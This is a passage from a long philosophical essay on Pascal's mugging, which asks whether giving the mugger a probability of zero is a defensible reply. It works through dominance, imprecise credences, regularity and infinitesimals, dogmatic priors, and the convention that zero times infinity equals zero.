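The first term is the value of the worst outcome, which is the least one can get. Each later term is the extra value of reaching a higher level, multiplied by the chance of reaching it. These extra values are never negative, so if one act has at least as high a chance as another of reaching each level, its expected utility can't be lower.

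Although this proof uses expected utility, people who reject expected utility can still accept dominance, and Bradley says that most theories of choice under risk include it. Here it is applied to Bostrom's mugger, with a known chance of zero:

| Chance of doing at least this well | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 − 1 happy days gained | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing gained or lost | 0 | 1 |
| One happy day lost | 1 | 1 |

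Refusing dominates paying, and the table doesn't multiply any probability by a value. Since only the order of the outcomes matters, we could replace the first row with 3^^^^3 lives, or even an infinite reward, and the chances would stay the same. So someone who knows that the chance is zero doesn't need to work out what zero times infinity is.

The result depends on the chance being exactly zero. If the chance is known to be 10^−16, the first two entries under "Pay" become 10^−16. Paying then has the higher chance of the best outcome and refusing has the higher chance of avoiding a loss, so neither dominates unless one also counts her uncertainty about everything else of value in the world, as Christian Tarsney proposes.

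Bradley introduces Choice from Chance as a principle for people who "know" the chances, but his formal version requires a credence of 1, so the woman with a credence of 99.9999999% doesn't qualify. By the Principal Principle, a person who does qualify must already have a credence of zero that the mugger will deliver, so she has denied the first premise of the mugging. Dominance gives her a good reason to refuse, but it can't persuade anyone who still has a doubt.

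Even a known chance can be a bad guide if a person has better information than the chance reflects. Bradley discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which armour raises a soldier's chance of surviving a battle. An oracle who is never wrong tells the soldier that he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. He should surely leave the armour behind, although it seems to raise his chance of survival. Bradley replies that a soldier who is certain of the oracle's prediction should no longer think he has any chance of surviving in armour. This seems right, and the case is hardly a problem for Pascal anyway, because he has no oracle to vouch for the mugger.

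Bradley's proof is also limited by its assumption, made for simplicity, that utility takes only finitely many values and so has a highest and a lowest. A single offer from the mugger fits this assumption because it has only three outcomes. But the mugging as a whole does not, because its second premise is that there is always a possible outcome worth more than the last. The proof therefore covers each particular refusal, but not an infinite reward or a mugger who may name any payoff.

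### Refusing to have a credence

Pascal got into trouble by giving the mugger a probability, which Masrani thinks he had no obligation to do. Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* is part of a dispute about longtermism, the view that positively influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. It responds to a commenter who says that we must assign probabilities to claims about the world or be open to a Dutch book.

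A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that a claim is true and 0.9 that it is false. She regards $0.90 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.80 and gets back $1 either way. She can avoid this only if her two credences add up to 1, and similar arguments support the other rules of probability.

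Masrani's answer is that the argument takes for granted that she has credences. In his account, it rests on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any measure of belief must behave like a probability if it meets three conditions:

1. Each belief has a strength that a single real number can represent.
2. The strength of one's belief in not-*P* depends only on the strength of one's belief in *P*.
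3. The strength of one's belief in "*P* and *Q*" depends only on the strength of one's belief in *Q* and of one's belief in *P* given *Q*.

Masrani calls the first of these the credence assumption and declines to make it. No law of nature requires it, and it has the questionable consequence that, for any two claims, either one is more plausible than the other or they are exactly equally plausible.

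He is partly right. A Dutch book shows that a person's betting prices must be consistent with each other if she has any, but it doesn't show that she must have them, since someone who turns down every bet can't lose money on one. However, the Dutch book argument doesn't need Cox's theorem, because it can start from a person's choices instead of her beliefs. People who decline to have credences still have to choose whether to buy insurance, have an operation or hand over a wallet. If one of them accepts some odds and refuses others, a clever bookmaker may be able to combine her choices into a sure loss. Masrani's earlier letter, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, adds that Dutch books concern idealized rational agents and not real people, who are irrational in well-documented ways. This is less convincing, because evidence that people bet badly doesn't refute an argument about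 how they ought to bet.

The letter also discusses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. An alien craft is about to land in the United States, and nobody has a statistical model of what will happen next. The President would probably put the military on alert, but not the banana plantations. Alexander infers that the President must think an attack more probable than a request for bananas. In Masrani's account, the President doesn't need a probability at any stage. The President thinks of some options, discards the ones that don't survive criticism, asks advisers to criticize the rest, and keeps going until one option withstands criticism better than the others. How long this takes depends on how important the decision is.

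This procedure would work quite well against Pascal's mugger. Pascal could object that a man who can produce any amount of happiness has no obvious need for ten livres. He could also suggest an option missing from the decision table, such as getting one happy day in advance. If the mugger brought up expected value, Pascal could treat it as one more argument to criticize. Masrani accepts such calculations when the actions, consequences and utilities are clear and there are many repeated trials, but the mugger is offering only one.

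However, the procedure doesn't settle how seriously to take a remote possibility. Some unlikely one-off dangers deserve precautions, but the mugger's story presumably doesn't. A critic who says that the story is too far-fetched but that a particular danger isn't seems to be comparing their probabilities without using the word.

### No probability, or a range of them

Masrani's position doesn't support the zero-probability reply. In the letter, he says that the objective probability of a one-off event is "undefined", because there is nothing to measure. If the probability is zero, the expected utility of paying Bostrom's mugger is −1 happy day, which is worse than the 0 that Pascal gets by refusing. If there is no probability, paying has no expected utility, and we can't say that it is better or worse than refusing. Hájek and Jackson make a similar point about Pascal's Wager. Even an infinite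 expected utility isn't greater than an undefined one, because "greater than" needs a quantity on both sides. The calculation therefore can't prove that Pascal should pay or that he should refuse.

Another, less drastic way to avoid giving an exact number is to give a range. Hardly anyone has a precise credence that a neighbour has a tin of tuna in the cupboard, but most people could rule out some numbers as too high or too low. The range that remains is an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise set of credences and together represent the person's opinion.

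These are the results for the mugger's offer of 10^18 happy days in return for one:

| Probability that he delivers | Expected utility of paying | Does paying beat refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | No |
| 10^−16 | 99 | Yes |
| Undefined | Undefined | No answer |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10^−16 | Anywhere from −1 to 99 | The committee disagrees |

In the last row, committee members with a credence below 10^−18 favour refusing, and those with a credence above it favour paying. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, and Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, discuss several rules for such disagreements. Applied to the mugger, they give conflicting answers:

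| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximin: choose the option with the best worst-case expected utility | Refuse, since 0 is better than −1 |
| Maximax: choose the option with the best best-case expected utility | Pay, since 99 is better than 0 |
| Minimax regret: keep the largest possible shortfall as small as possible | Pay, since the shortfall is at most 1, against 99 for refusing |
| Optimism–pessimism: average the best and worst cases, with fixed weights | Pay if the best case has more than 1% of the weight |
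| E-admissibility: choose any option that some committee member ranks first | Either |

Maximin is the only rule that requires refusal whatever the weights, and it is very cautious. Duncan compares two lotteries. One pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and $200 otherwise, and the other pays $99 for a red ball and $10,000 otherwise. If we know nothing about how many balls are red, maximin favours the first lottery because its worst payoff is one dollar higher.

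Imprecise credences create problems of their own. Suppose your credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and someone offers you two bets. The first wins $3 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't, and the second wins $3 if it doesn't rain and loses $2 if it does. Each bet has negative expected value on some credences in that range, so a permissive rule would let you refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee a profit of $1. Neiva describes this kind of problem as one of the main challenges to imprecise credences. It comes from Adam Elga, who argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that rational credences are precise.

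### Ranges that include zero

Alan Hájek used imprecise credences to attack Pascal's Wager. Suppose an agnostic's credence in God ranges from 0 to some higher number. Wagering for God has infinite expected utility at every positive credence in the range, but at 0 it is worth only what a religious life is worth in a world without God. If a secular life is better in such a world, wagering is the better choice at every positive credence and the worse choice at 0, so rationality doesn't require it. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, points out that Pascal needed his conclusion to hold for every probability except those of strict atheists, who give God a probability of zero. An agnostic whose range includes zero therefore includes the strict atheist's probability, for which the conclusion fails.

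The argument fits the mugging even better than Pascal's wager, because a person who pays a fraud is plainly worse off than one who doesn't, whereas the wager leaves us to ask whether a secular life is happier than a religious one. The member with a credence of zero will vote against paying, however much the mugger offers.

Duncan thinks it is dogmatic to include such a member. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, a credence of zero stays at zero, so the bottom of the range would never rise, even if a voice boomed from the sky and the sea parted in front of many independent witnesses. Duncan also objects that a person with this range could refuse to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists. This second objection is less persuasive here, because the mugger also asks Pascal to give up something small for a tiny probability of something huge. Anyone who thinks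 Pascal should keep his wallet may think that one should keep the penny as well.

Susanna Rinard accepts that the Wager fails for an agnostic whose range includes zero, but denies that a rational person can have such a range. *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* reports that Rinard (2018) gives three arguments for this denial, which apply to any contingent claim, one that could be true or false. Neiva states the norm behind them, which is that every member of the committee must be more confident in a contingent claim than in a contradiction, and less confident in it than in a logical truth. A contradiction has probability zero, so every member must give the claim a positive probability. If the mugger's powers are possible at all, this rules out a member who gives them probability zero and so can't be persuaded by any promised reward.

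Rinard's reply rescues the Wager but does less for the mugger. Suppose the range contains every number between 0 and 1/100 but not 0 itself. An infinite reward makes the Wager the better choice at every credence in this range. The mugger, however, has to name a finite reward. If he offers 10^18 happy days, refusing is still better at credences below 10^−18. If he offers 10^30, refusing is still better at credences below 10^−30. For each credence, some finite offer is large enough to make paying him the better choice, but no finite offer is large enough for all of them. To guarantee that one would be, we would have to exclude every credence below some positive number, and the ban on zero doesn't do that.

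Duncan's worry about dogmatism still applies in a slightly different form, though. Suppose the mugger performs a miracle that is a thousand times more probable if his powers are real than if they aren't. Every member of the committee becomes more confident in him. But the range still contains credences as close to zero as we like, because however small the odds, some member started with odds a thousand times smaller. The person is safe from the mugger's promises, but even a hundred such miracles wouldn't raise the bottom of her range.

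## Probability zero, impossibility and evidence

Rinard's objection to credences of zero applies regularity, the principle that a rational person gives every possible claim a credence above 0. How much this forbids depends on what "possible" means. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek rejects the version that covers everything logically possible. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but anyone who understands it can rule it out. He also rejects the version that covers everything metaphysically possible, meaning everything that is true in some possible world. There could have been a world without any thinking beings, but a person who wonders whether she lives in it already knows that she doesn't. He thinks the most plausible version covers everything doxastically possible, meaning everything a person isn't certain is false.

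*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue, and its mugger relies on the metaphysical version. When Pascal offers a range of probabilities that goes down to "infinitesimally above zero", the mugger asks whether everything metaphysically possible shouldn't have a non-zero probability. The doxastic version would help the mugger less, because it rules out a credence of zero only if Pascal has a lingering doubt. Pascal could still be certain that the mugger is lying, though he would have to explain why he is certain.

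### Starting from zero

The best-known argument for regularity is the one behind Duncan's worry about dogmatism, that a credence of zero can never rise. Let *M* be the claim that the mugger's powers are real, and *E* some new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the credence she should have in *M* after learning *E*:

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*E* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*E*)

If P(*M*) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0, so the answer is 0 for any evidence that had a positive probability.

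A tiny positive credence behaves quite differently, which is easiest to see with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E* | not-*M*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the powers are real than if they aren't. Suppose the starting credence is 10^−20, so the odds are about 10^−20 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 10^20. Then

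10^−20 × 10^20 = 1

The odds are now even, so the credence is about one half. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 10^20 to 1 in the mugger's favour. A credence that started at zero would still be zero after both pieces of evidence.

Suppose the mugger correctly predicts 67 tosses of a fair coin. A fraud would manage this by luck about once in 1.5 × 10^20 attempts, so if a real wizard would always succeed, the likelihood ratio is large enough to overcome a prior credence of 10^−20. But if there is even a one-in-a-million probability that a fraud could rig the tosses, the likelihood ratio is at most a million, and the credence rises only to about 10^−14. A person can therefore see a very impressive demonstration and remain almost sure that it is a trick, without assigning probability zero to the mugger being a wizard.

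Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms defended regularity on these grounds. Lewis wrote that someone without it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that a claim with probability zero can become credible if one learns something else that had probability zero. Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a line. The probability that it hits the exact midpoint is zero, but a person who learned that it had done so should believe it.

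The usual formula for conditional probability can't deliver this result, because it would divide by zero. Easwaran therefore treats conditional probability as basic, as Karl Popper did, and requires only that

P(*A* | *B*) × P(*B*) = P(*A* and *B*)

When P(*B*) is 0, both sides of the multiplication rule P(*A* | *B*)P(*B*) = P(*A* and *B*) are 0, so P(*A* | *B*) can take any value from 0 to 1. Earman's *Believing the Unbelievable* finds that the repairs proposed for updating on zero-probability events help only temporarily.

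Some people think that nobody could ever learn a zero-probability proposition, because doing so would take infinitely precise observation. Easwaran also replies that, if this is right, it isn't stubborn to go on disbelieving such propositions, because no evidence for them will ever arrive.

This works for darts but not for the mugger. The evidence that would support him is coarse and public, such as Duncan's parted sea or a run of correct predictions. Each of these has a positive probability even if he is a fraud, because tricks and hallucinations happen. By Bayes' theorem, a person who starts at probability zero must therefore stay there after seeing any of this evidence, and the charge of stubbornness seems fair here.

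Another argument for regularity is that if Pascal assigns probability zero to both a contradiction and the mugger's story, he seems to find them equally credible, which he presumably doesn't. Easwaran replies that unconditional probabilities needn't capture every difference in confidence. If Pascal learned that either the story or a contradiction was true, he would be sure it was the story. His conditional probabilities reflect this difference even though both claims have an unconditional probability of zero. If Easwaran is right, Rinard's norm is a much weaker objection to assigning probability zero, because a person can be more confident in a possible claim than in a contradiction without giving it a higher unconditional probability.

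### An atom that decays at exactly noon

The case against regularity begins with events that can happen but seem to have no positive probability. Hájek and Jackson use the example of a radium atom that decays at exactly noon. Suppose we know that it will decay between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and that no moment is favoured over any other. The probability that it decays within a second of noon is 1 in 3,600, and the probability that it decays within a thousandth of a second of noon is 1 in 3,600,000. Noon lies inside every such interval, however short, so the probability of decay at exactly noon must be smaller than every positive real number.

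The instants can't all have the same positive probability, however small. If each had a probability of one in a billion, any billion and one of them would have a total probability above 1. But the atom has to decay at some instant, and noon is as possible as the rest. Probability theorists therefore usually give each instant a probability of zero. The decay at noon is then a null event, meaning that its probability is zero, but it may still occur.

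Lewis and Skyrms proposed to save regularity with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. The atom's decay at noon could then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. Hájek describes what follows as an arms race, because the space of outcomes can include infinitesimals too. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line whose points can be infinitesimally far apart. Each point lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width, so its probability is again smaller than every positive number in the system. Hájek credits Alexander Pruss with a general proof that regularity fails whenever there are more possible outcomes than probability values.

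An infinitesimal credence wouldn't help Bostrom's mugger much, because multiplying it by any finite number of happy days gives an infinitesimal value, which is less than the one happy day that Pascal's wallet is worth. Easwaran points out that an infinitesimal credence is also almost as hard to raise as a credence of zero, because ordinary evidence multiplies the odds by a finite number and leaves them infinitesimal. The mugger needs a credence that is an ordinary positive number, and regularity alone doesn't provide one.

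### An endless run of heads

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that some possible events must have probability zero even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and the tosses are independent.

1. Let *p* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *q* the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.
2. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads and so must all the rest. Since the tosses are independent, *p* = ½ × *q*.
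3. Both runs are endless series of tosses of the same coin at the same intervals. One begins a second later than the other, which shouldn't affect its probability. So *p* = *q*.
4. Therefore *p* = *p*/2, and *p* = 0.

If probabilities are ordinary real numbers, a shorter argument gives the same result. The probability of *n* heads in a row is 1/2^*n*, which falls below every positive real number as *n* grows, so an endless run can only have probability zero. This argument doesn't rule out an infinitesimal probability, but Williamson's does, because it requires the probability to equal half of itself. Infinitesimals follow the usual rules of arithmetic, so half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal, and only zero equals its own half.

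Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, disputes the third step. Only one sequence of results makes every toss heads. Two sequences make every toss from the second onwards heads, because the first toss can be either heads or tails. If each complete sequence has the same infinitesimal probability *ε*, then *p* is *ε* and *q* is 2*ε*. This agrees with the second step, since *ε* is half of 2*ε*, and no contradiction follows. Howson adds that earlier mathematical work showed such assignments to be consistent.

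He is right that they are consistent, but the third step compares physical runs of tosses rather than sets of sequences. This is clearer in Williamson's second version of the story, where a second, identical coin starts its own endless series just as the first coin makes its second toss. From then on, the two coins are tossed at the same times. If we treat the second coin's series as we treated the first's, its probability of landing heads every time is *ε*, while the first coin's probability of landing heads every time from that moment on is 2*ε*. The only difference between them is that the first coin was tossed once beforehand, and it is hard to believe that this doubles its chances.

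Ruth Weintraub replied that the two runs differ in their timing and that one contains the other. Parker (2021), in *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument*, answers that these aren't qualitative differences, and that chances plausibly depend on the qualities of a set-up.

A spinner raises the same problem without needing infinite time. The points on a circle at 0, √2, 2√2, 3√2 degrees and so on never repeat. Pruss uses sets of this kind in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*. Rotating the whole set by √2 degrees moves each point to the next one, leaving the same set without the point at 0. On a fair spinner, rotating a set shouldn't change its probability, so removing the point at 0 doesn't change it either, and that point has probability zero. Howson's objection about one sequence against two doesn't apply here, because the rotation matches the two sets point for point.

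A defender of regularity can still say that the spinner isn't perfectly symmetrical and that rotation changes the probability by an infinitesimal amount. Howson accepts discrepancies of this size, which no experiment could detect. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues from similar cases that the problem is more serious than it looks, because physical laws that are the same at every place and time couldn't determine regular chances.

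Williamson's position also has a problem, because reasoning like his can conflict with the rule "prefer what pays more in every case". Pruss considers a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, positive and negative, and a bet that pays slightly more for each higher number without ever exceeding some limit. Suppose the payoffs shift by one, so that each ticket pays what the next higher one used to pay. The shifted bet pays more whichever ticket wins, so one should prefer it. But the lottery looks the same after the shift, so by reasoning like Williamson's one should be indifferent. Pruss constructs a subtler conflict of this kind with a sequence of coin tosses that is infinite in both directions. One solution he suggests is to apply the rule only to bets that somebody could carry out.

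On balance, regularity looks too strong as a universal rule. Few people have as good a reason to believe it as they have to believe that two exactly similar runs of tosses have the same chance.

### The mugger is not a point on a line

Anyone who rejects regularity may give probability zero to some things that could happen, so the zero-probability reply isn't automatically irrational. But noon, for example, gets probability zero because it is one of infinitely many equally probable instants whose total probability can't exceed 1. That reason doesn't apply to the claim that a man in an alley has unusual powers and will keep his word.

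One could try to treat the mugger's offer similarly, since a wizard might offer infinitely many things and this man has named only one. Hájek and Jackson report that Sylvia Wenmackers considered an argument like this about Pascal's God, asking whether the infinite range of possible deities could justify an infinitesimal credence in one of them. For the mugger, the argument seems to fail because the alternatives aren't equally likely. He has promised 10^18 happy days, and if he is genuine, he will probably deliver that number. Similarly, a particular lottery ticket has a tiny probability of winning before the draw, but we usually believe a newspaper that prints its number the next morning.

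A person can have a credence of zero in a claim without being certain that it is false, but this doesn't help the mugger's victim either. Hájek and Jackson give the example of someone who thinks God's existence is possible but gives it probability zero, and they add that such a credence may still be dogmatic and unsupported by the evidence. The victim still needs a reason for her credence of zero that concerns the mugger.

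### Choosing a prior to avoid being mugged

The dogmatic solution gives a different kind of reason for assigning probability zero to scenarios in which we could affect an infinite amount of value. If we assigned them any higher probability, people who threaten or promise infinite amounts could exploit us. Defenders of this solution have to deny that our decisions could make an infinite difference to the universe, but they can accept that the universe is infinite.

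It appeals partly because the alternatives are unattractive. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket that guarantees one more happy year. The devil offers her a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, she has a chance below 10^−21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and she dies that night.

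Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such gambles has one of three defects. It may be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure good for a tiny probability of a big enough one. It may be timid, and sometimes advise against a slight extra risk however much there is to gain. Or it may reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

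A dogmatist can accept a reckless theory and hope to avoid most of its practical consequences, because her starting probabilities make enormous payoffs improbable enough to ignore. This might help against a stranger in an alley, whose odds we have to estimate ourselves, but it wouldn't help against the devil, because the thought experiment specifies his odds.

The obvious objection to this is that one should work out what is likely before deciding what to do. A man who can't afford flood insurance doesn't make his house any safer by deciding that the probability of a flood is zero. Hiller and Hasan make the same objection in their dialogue. Whenever the mugger improves his offer, Pascal replaces his probabilities with ones that fall faster. Eventually Pascal admits that his only reason for the new figures is that he wants to keep his wallet, and the mugger accuses him of rationalizing.

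A defender can answer that all learning depends on assumptions we can't justify by evidence. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If we began by treating every possible sequence of 100 tosses as equally probable, the two sequences that remain are still equally probable, and the next toss is fifty-fifty. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, we must start by favouring some sequences over others, usually the simpler ones. We accept this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, because we couldn't get by without it, and the defender can argue that we should accept the dogmatic prior for the same reason.

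The comparison has two problems. Usefulness doesn't single out one prior, because a rule that favoured simple hypotheses with one arbitrary exception would be nearly as useful. More seriously, a preference for simplicity can give complicated hypotheses a positive probability, so evidence can overturn it, but no evidence with a positive probability can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

Someone who wakes up in what appears to be heaven might reasonably suspect that she has gone mad, but suppose she eventually rules that out. She began with a credence of 10^−20 that heaven would last forever, and she thinks that if it won't, there is an even chance each year that it will end. If it has lasted 67 years, her credence that it will last forever exceeds one half. If she were less sure how soon a temporary heaven would end, she would need more time to reach that level of credence, but she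 could still reach it. A dogmatist who believed that an everlasting heaven would be infinitely good, and that her choices could affect whether she stayed in it, would still give its lasting forever a probability of zero after a million years.

The most ambitious defence is that the zero isn't a belief at all. The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's preferences. In his framework, *A* is more probable than *B* for someone if she would rather have a prize depend on *A* than on *B*. Savage's axioms constrain how these preferences fit together, but they leave her initial probabilities largely open and don't require a positive probability for everything conceivable. A dogmatist can therefore say that her zero merely describes how she will choose.

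This answers the charge of believing something for convenience, but it also means the zero can't be a reason to refuse. If Pascal refuses to pay because the probability is zero, and the probability is zero because he refuses to pay, he hasn't explained why refusing is sensible. A defender may reply that everyone has to choose starting probabilities somehow, and that she updates hers on evidence like anyone else. She does update her other probabilities, but evidence will never change this one, because it starts at zero.

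Savage's own test also shows that assigning probability zero does more than protect against infinite threats. Suppose an oracle lets the woman in heaven choose between winning $100 if she can affect an infinite amount of value and winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. If she is a dogmatist, she has to choose the coin, even if it would need to land heads a million times. Only $100 is at stake, so she can't explain her choice as a refusal to let infinite stakes determine what she does. She is treating the scenario as less likely than a million heads, which is strange after a long enough time in heaven.

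Savage instead thought one could reasonably postulate that no act has infinite utility, theological questions aside, and he took this to mean that utility is bounded. On that view, the woman can come to believe that heaven will last forever, as long as she denies that it would be infinitely good.

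## What zero times infinity means in a decision

The woman in heaven had to think about an infinite payoff. Pascal doesn't, because the mugging involves no infinite utilities, as Kosonen notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). If Pascal gives the mugger a probability of zero, the promised days add

0 × 10^18 = 0

to the expected utility of paying. All that is left is the loss of the wallet. Yudkowsky's stranger does no better, since 0 × 3^^^^3 is also 0. The common objection, that the product is undefined, is simply wrong about both versions of the story.

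3^^^^3 is finite, so half of it is a smaller number and zero times it is zero, just as with 12. Its size doesn't justify treating it as infinite here. Raising the offer forever doesn't help the mugger either. Each new promise is another finite number, so every product is zero, and the limit of those products is also zero.

The objection is a problem for the zero-probability reply only if the payoff is infinite, as in Pascal's Wager, or the probability approaches zero without reaching it.

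### When both numbers are moving

Suppose Pascal becomes more sceptical as the promise grows. At stage *n* of the haggling he gives the mugger a probability of 1/*n*, and the mugger offers a payoff that also depends on *n*. Here are the results for three different payoffs:

| Payoff at stage *n* | Probability × payoff | At *n* = 100 | At *n* = 10,000 | At *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*n* | 1/√*n* | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
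| *n* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *n*² | *n* | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row the probability tends to 0 and the payoff tends to infinity, but the product tends to 0 in the first row, stays at 1 in the second and grows without bound in the third. A payoff of 7*n* would have kept the product at 7. So we can't tell what the product tends to if we know only that the probability tends to 0 and the payoff to infinity. Mathematicians therefore call 0 × ∞ an indeterminate form.

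This is probably where the objection comes from, since many people learn about 0 × ∞ in a calculus course, as a warning about limits. But the probability in the table is never zero, because at every stage Pascal thinks the mugger might be genuine. How quickly a reasonable person's credence would fall is an important question, but it doesn't arise for someone whose credence is zero from the start.

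Zero times infinity is also a problem in geometry. A line segment consists of infinitely many points, each of length zero, but multiplying the number of points by the length of each doesn't determine the segment's length. The segments from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2 have equally many points, because doubling pairs each number in the first with one in the second, yet the second segment is twice as long. Tao calls the product indeterminate for this reason in *An introduction to measure theory*, although a few pages earlier he sets ∞ × 0 = 0 in his rules for arithmetic with infinity.

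### Why measure theory makes it zero

Tao's segment example and his rule are consistent because 0 and ∞ stand for different quantities in each. In the example, ∞ is the number of pieces and 0 is the size of each piece. The rule is for integrals, where ∞ is the height of a graph and 0 is the width of the region where it is that high. A vertical line of infinite height and no width has no area. Expected utility is an integral of this kind, with payoffs as heights and probabilities as widths.

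Mathematicians find the integral of an infinite payoff by building up to it from below. Suppose a bet pays an infinite amount if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Cap the payoff at *n*, work out the expected value of the capped bet, and then raise the cap:

| Probability of the event | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 | Cap of *n* | Limit as the cap rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | *n*/1,000 | ∞ |
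| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bet's payoff is capped at *n*, and the cap is then raised without limit. If the probability of winning is positive, however small, the expected value grows past every finite number. If the probability is zero, the bet is worth *n* × 0 = 0 at every cap, so the limit is 0. The convention that 0 × ∞ = 0 is shorthand for this limit, which we can find without multiplying zero by infinity.

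One could instead keep the bet's payoff infinite and let the probability shrink to 0. At a probability of 1/*n* the bet is worth 1/*n* × ∞ = ∞ for every *n*, so the limit is ∞ and not 0. Tao points out this asymmetry and says it is why he defines integrals from below. The capping argument therefore explains the convention but doesn't quite prove that it is right for decisions, because a critic could ask why we should hold the probability fixed and not the payoff.

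There is a better argument, which starts from the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Suppose 0 × ∞ has some value *c*, either a number that isn't negative or ∞ itself. Since 0 = 0 + 0,

0 × ∞ = (0 + 0) × ∞ = (0 × ∞) + (0 × ∞)

and therefore *c* = *c* + *c*. Only 0 and ∞ satisfy this equation, which rules out 1, 7 and every other positive number. And ∞ would be a terrible choice, because a bet that pays an infinite reward if 2 + 2 = 5 would then be worth more than any sum of money.

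Leaving 0 × ∞ undefined, as the objection does, seems much worse than adopting the convention, because idle talk about null events could then make almost any choice incalculable. That silly bet would have an undefined value, and so would any act that someone attached it to. If a stranger announced that tea drinkers will go to heaven if 2 + 2 = 5, nobody could work out the expected utility of a cup of tea. We could avoid this by deleting impossible outcomes from the calculation, but the stranger could instead say that tea drinkers will go to heaven if a fair coin lands heads forever. We couldn't delete that outcome, because it is possible even though its probability is zero.

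Hájek and Jackson accept the convention that 0 × ∞ = 0 when they discuss Pascal's Wager. "Zero wins", they write, so an atheist who gives God's existence a probability of zero can resist the Wager. Graham Oppy's *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* also includes this convention among its rules for calculating with infinite utilities.

The expression ∞ − ∞ does cause serious trouble in these calculations. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) considers a coin toss with an infinite reward for heads and an infinite punishment for tails. Under the usual arithmetic, the toss has no expected utility, whether the coin is fair or biased nine to one in favour of heads. Yet almost anyone would prefer that biased coin to one biased nine to one in favour of tails. A mugger who might bring infinite bliss or infinite misery could put Pascal in this position, but only if Pascal gave both outcomes a positive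 probability. If both have probability zero, the sum is 0 − 0 = 0.

### Heaven on an endless run of heads

Tao adopted the rule because it makes integrals behave well. That doesn't show that an outcome with probability zero is worthless, and treating it as worthless sometimes gives the wrong answer.

Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, imagines a lottery that picks a positive whole number at random, with every number equally likely. Each ticket has probability zero of winning, for the same reason that the radium atom has probability zero of decaying at any given instant. (Some number has to win, but infinitely many zeros would normally add up to zero, so Vallentyne requires probabilities to add up only in finite collections.) A person who holds a thousand tickets also has probability zero of winning. If the prize is a million dollars, her tickets have an expected value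 of 0, the same as having no tickets, even though she might win and has nothing to lose. By the same calculation, ticket number 3 alone is worth as much as ticket number 3 and a million others.

This conflicts with statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Kosonen discusses a more dramatic example from Hájek. Two tickets depend on an endless series of tosses of a fair coin. If every toss lands heads, the holder of the first ticket goes to heaven and the holder of the second goes to hell. Otherwise nothing happens. An endless run of heads has probability zero, so both tickets have an expected utility of 0, and a person who cared only about expected utility would be indifferent between them.

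That can't be right, and Hájek and Easwaran suggest a sensible solution. When two options have the same expected utility, we can say that expected utility doesn't settle how they compare, and use dominance to break the tie. The first ticket then beats the second. Kosonen also mentions Jeffrey Sanford Russell's suggestion that it may be better to spare a child from malaria if a perfectly sharp dart hits one particular point than to do nothing, even though the probability of hitting that point is zero.

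Kosonen shows that the tiebreaker has a price. Consider three options:

- *A* pays $10 if every toss lands heads, and otherwise nothing.
- *B* pays $1 if every toss lands heads, and otherwise nothing.
- *C* is a certain loss of $10.

By dominance *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is clearly better than *C*. Continuity, the axiom that infinite utility violates, then requires some gamble between *A* and *C* to be as good as *B*, but no such gamble exists. For example, a gamble that gives *A* with a probability of 99.9999% and *C* with a probability of one in a million has an expected loss of a thousandth of a cent, while *B* has an expected value of 0. Any risk of *C* makes the gamble worse than *B*, and an extra $9 on a null event can't make up for it.

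This is a problem for someone who wants to keep the standard axioms. She can avoid it by applying dominance only to outcomes with positive probability, but then she has no reason to prefer heaven to hell in the coin case. The problem is smaller for people who think that infinite rewards are possible, because they have already given up Continuity. They also have the most use for the tiebreaker, because only they ever need to multiply zero by infinity.

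### A mugger who asks for nothing

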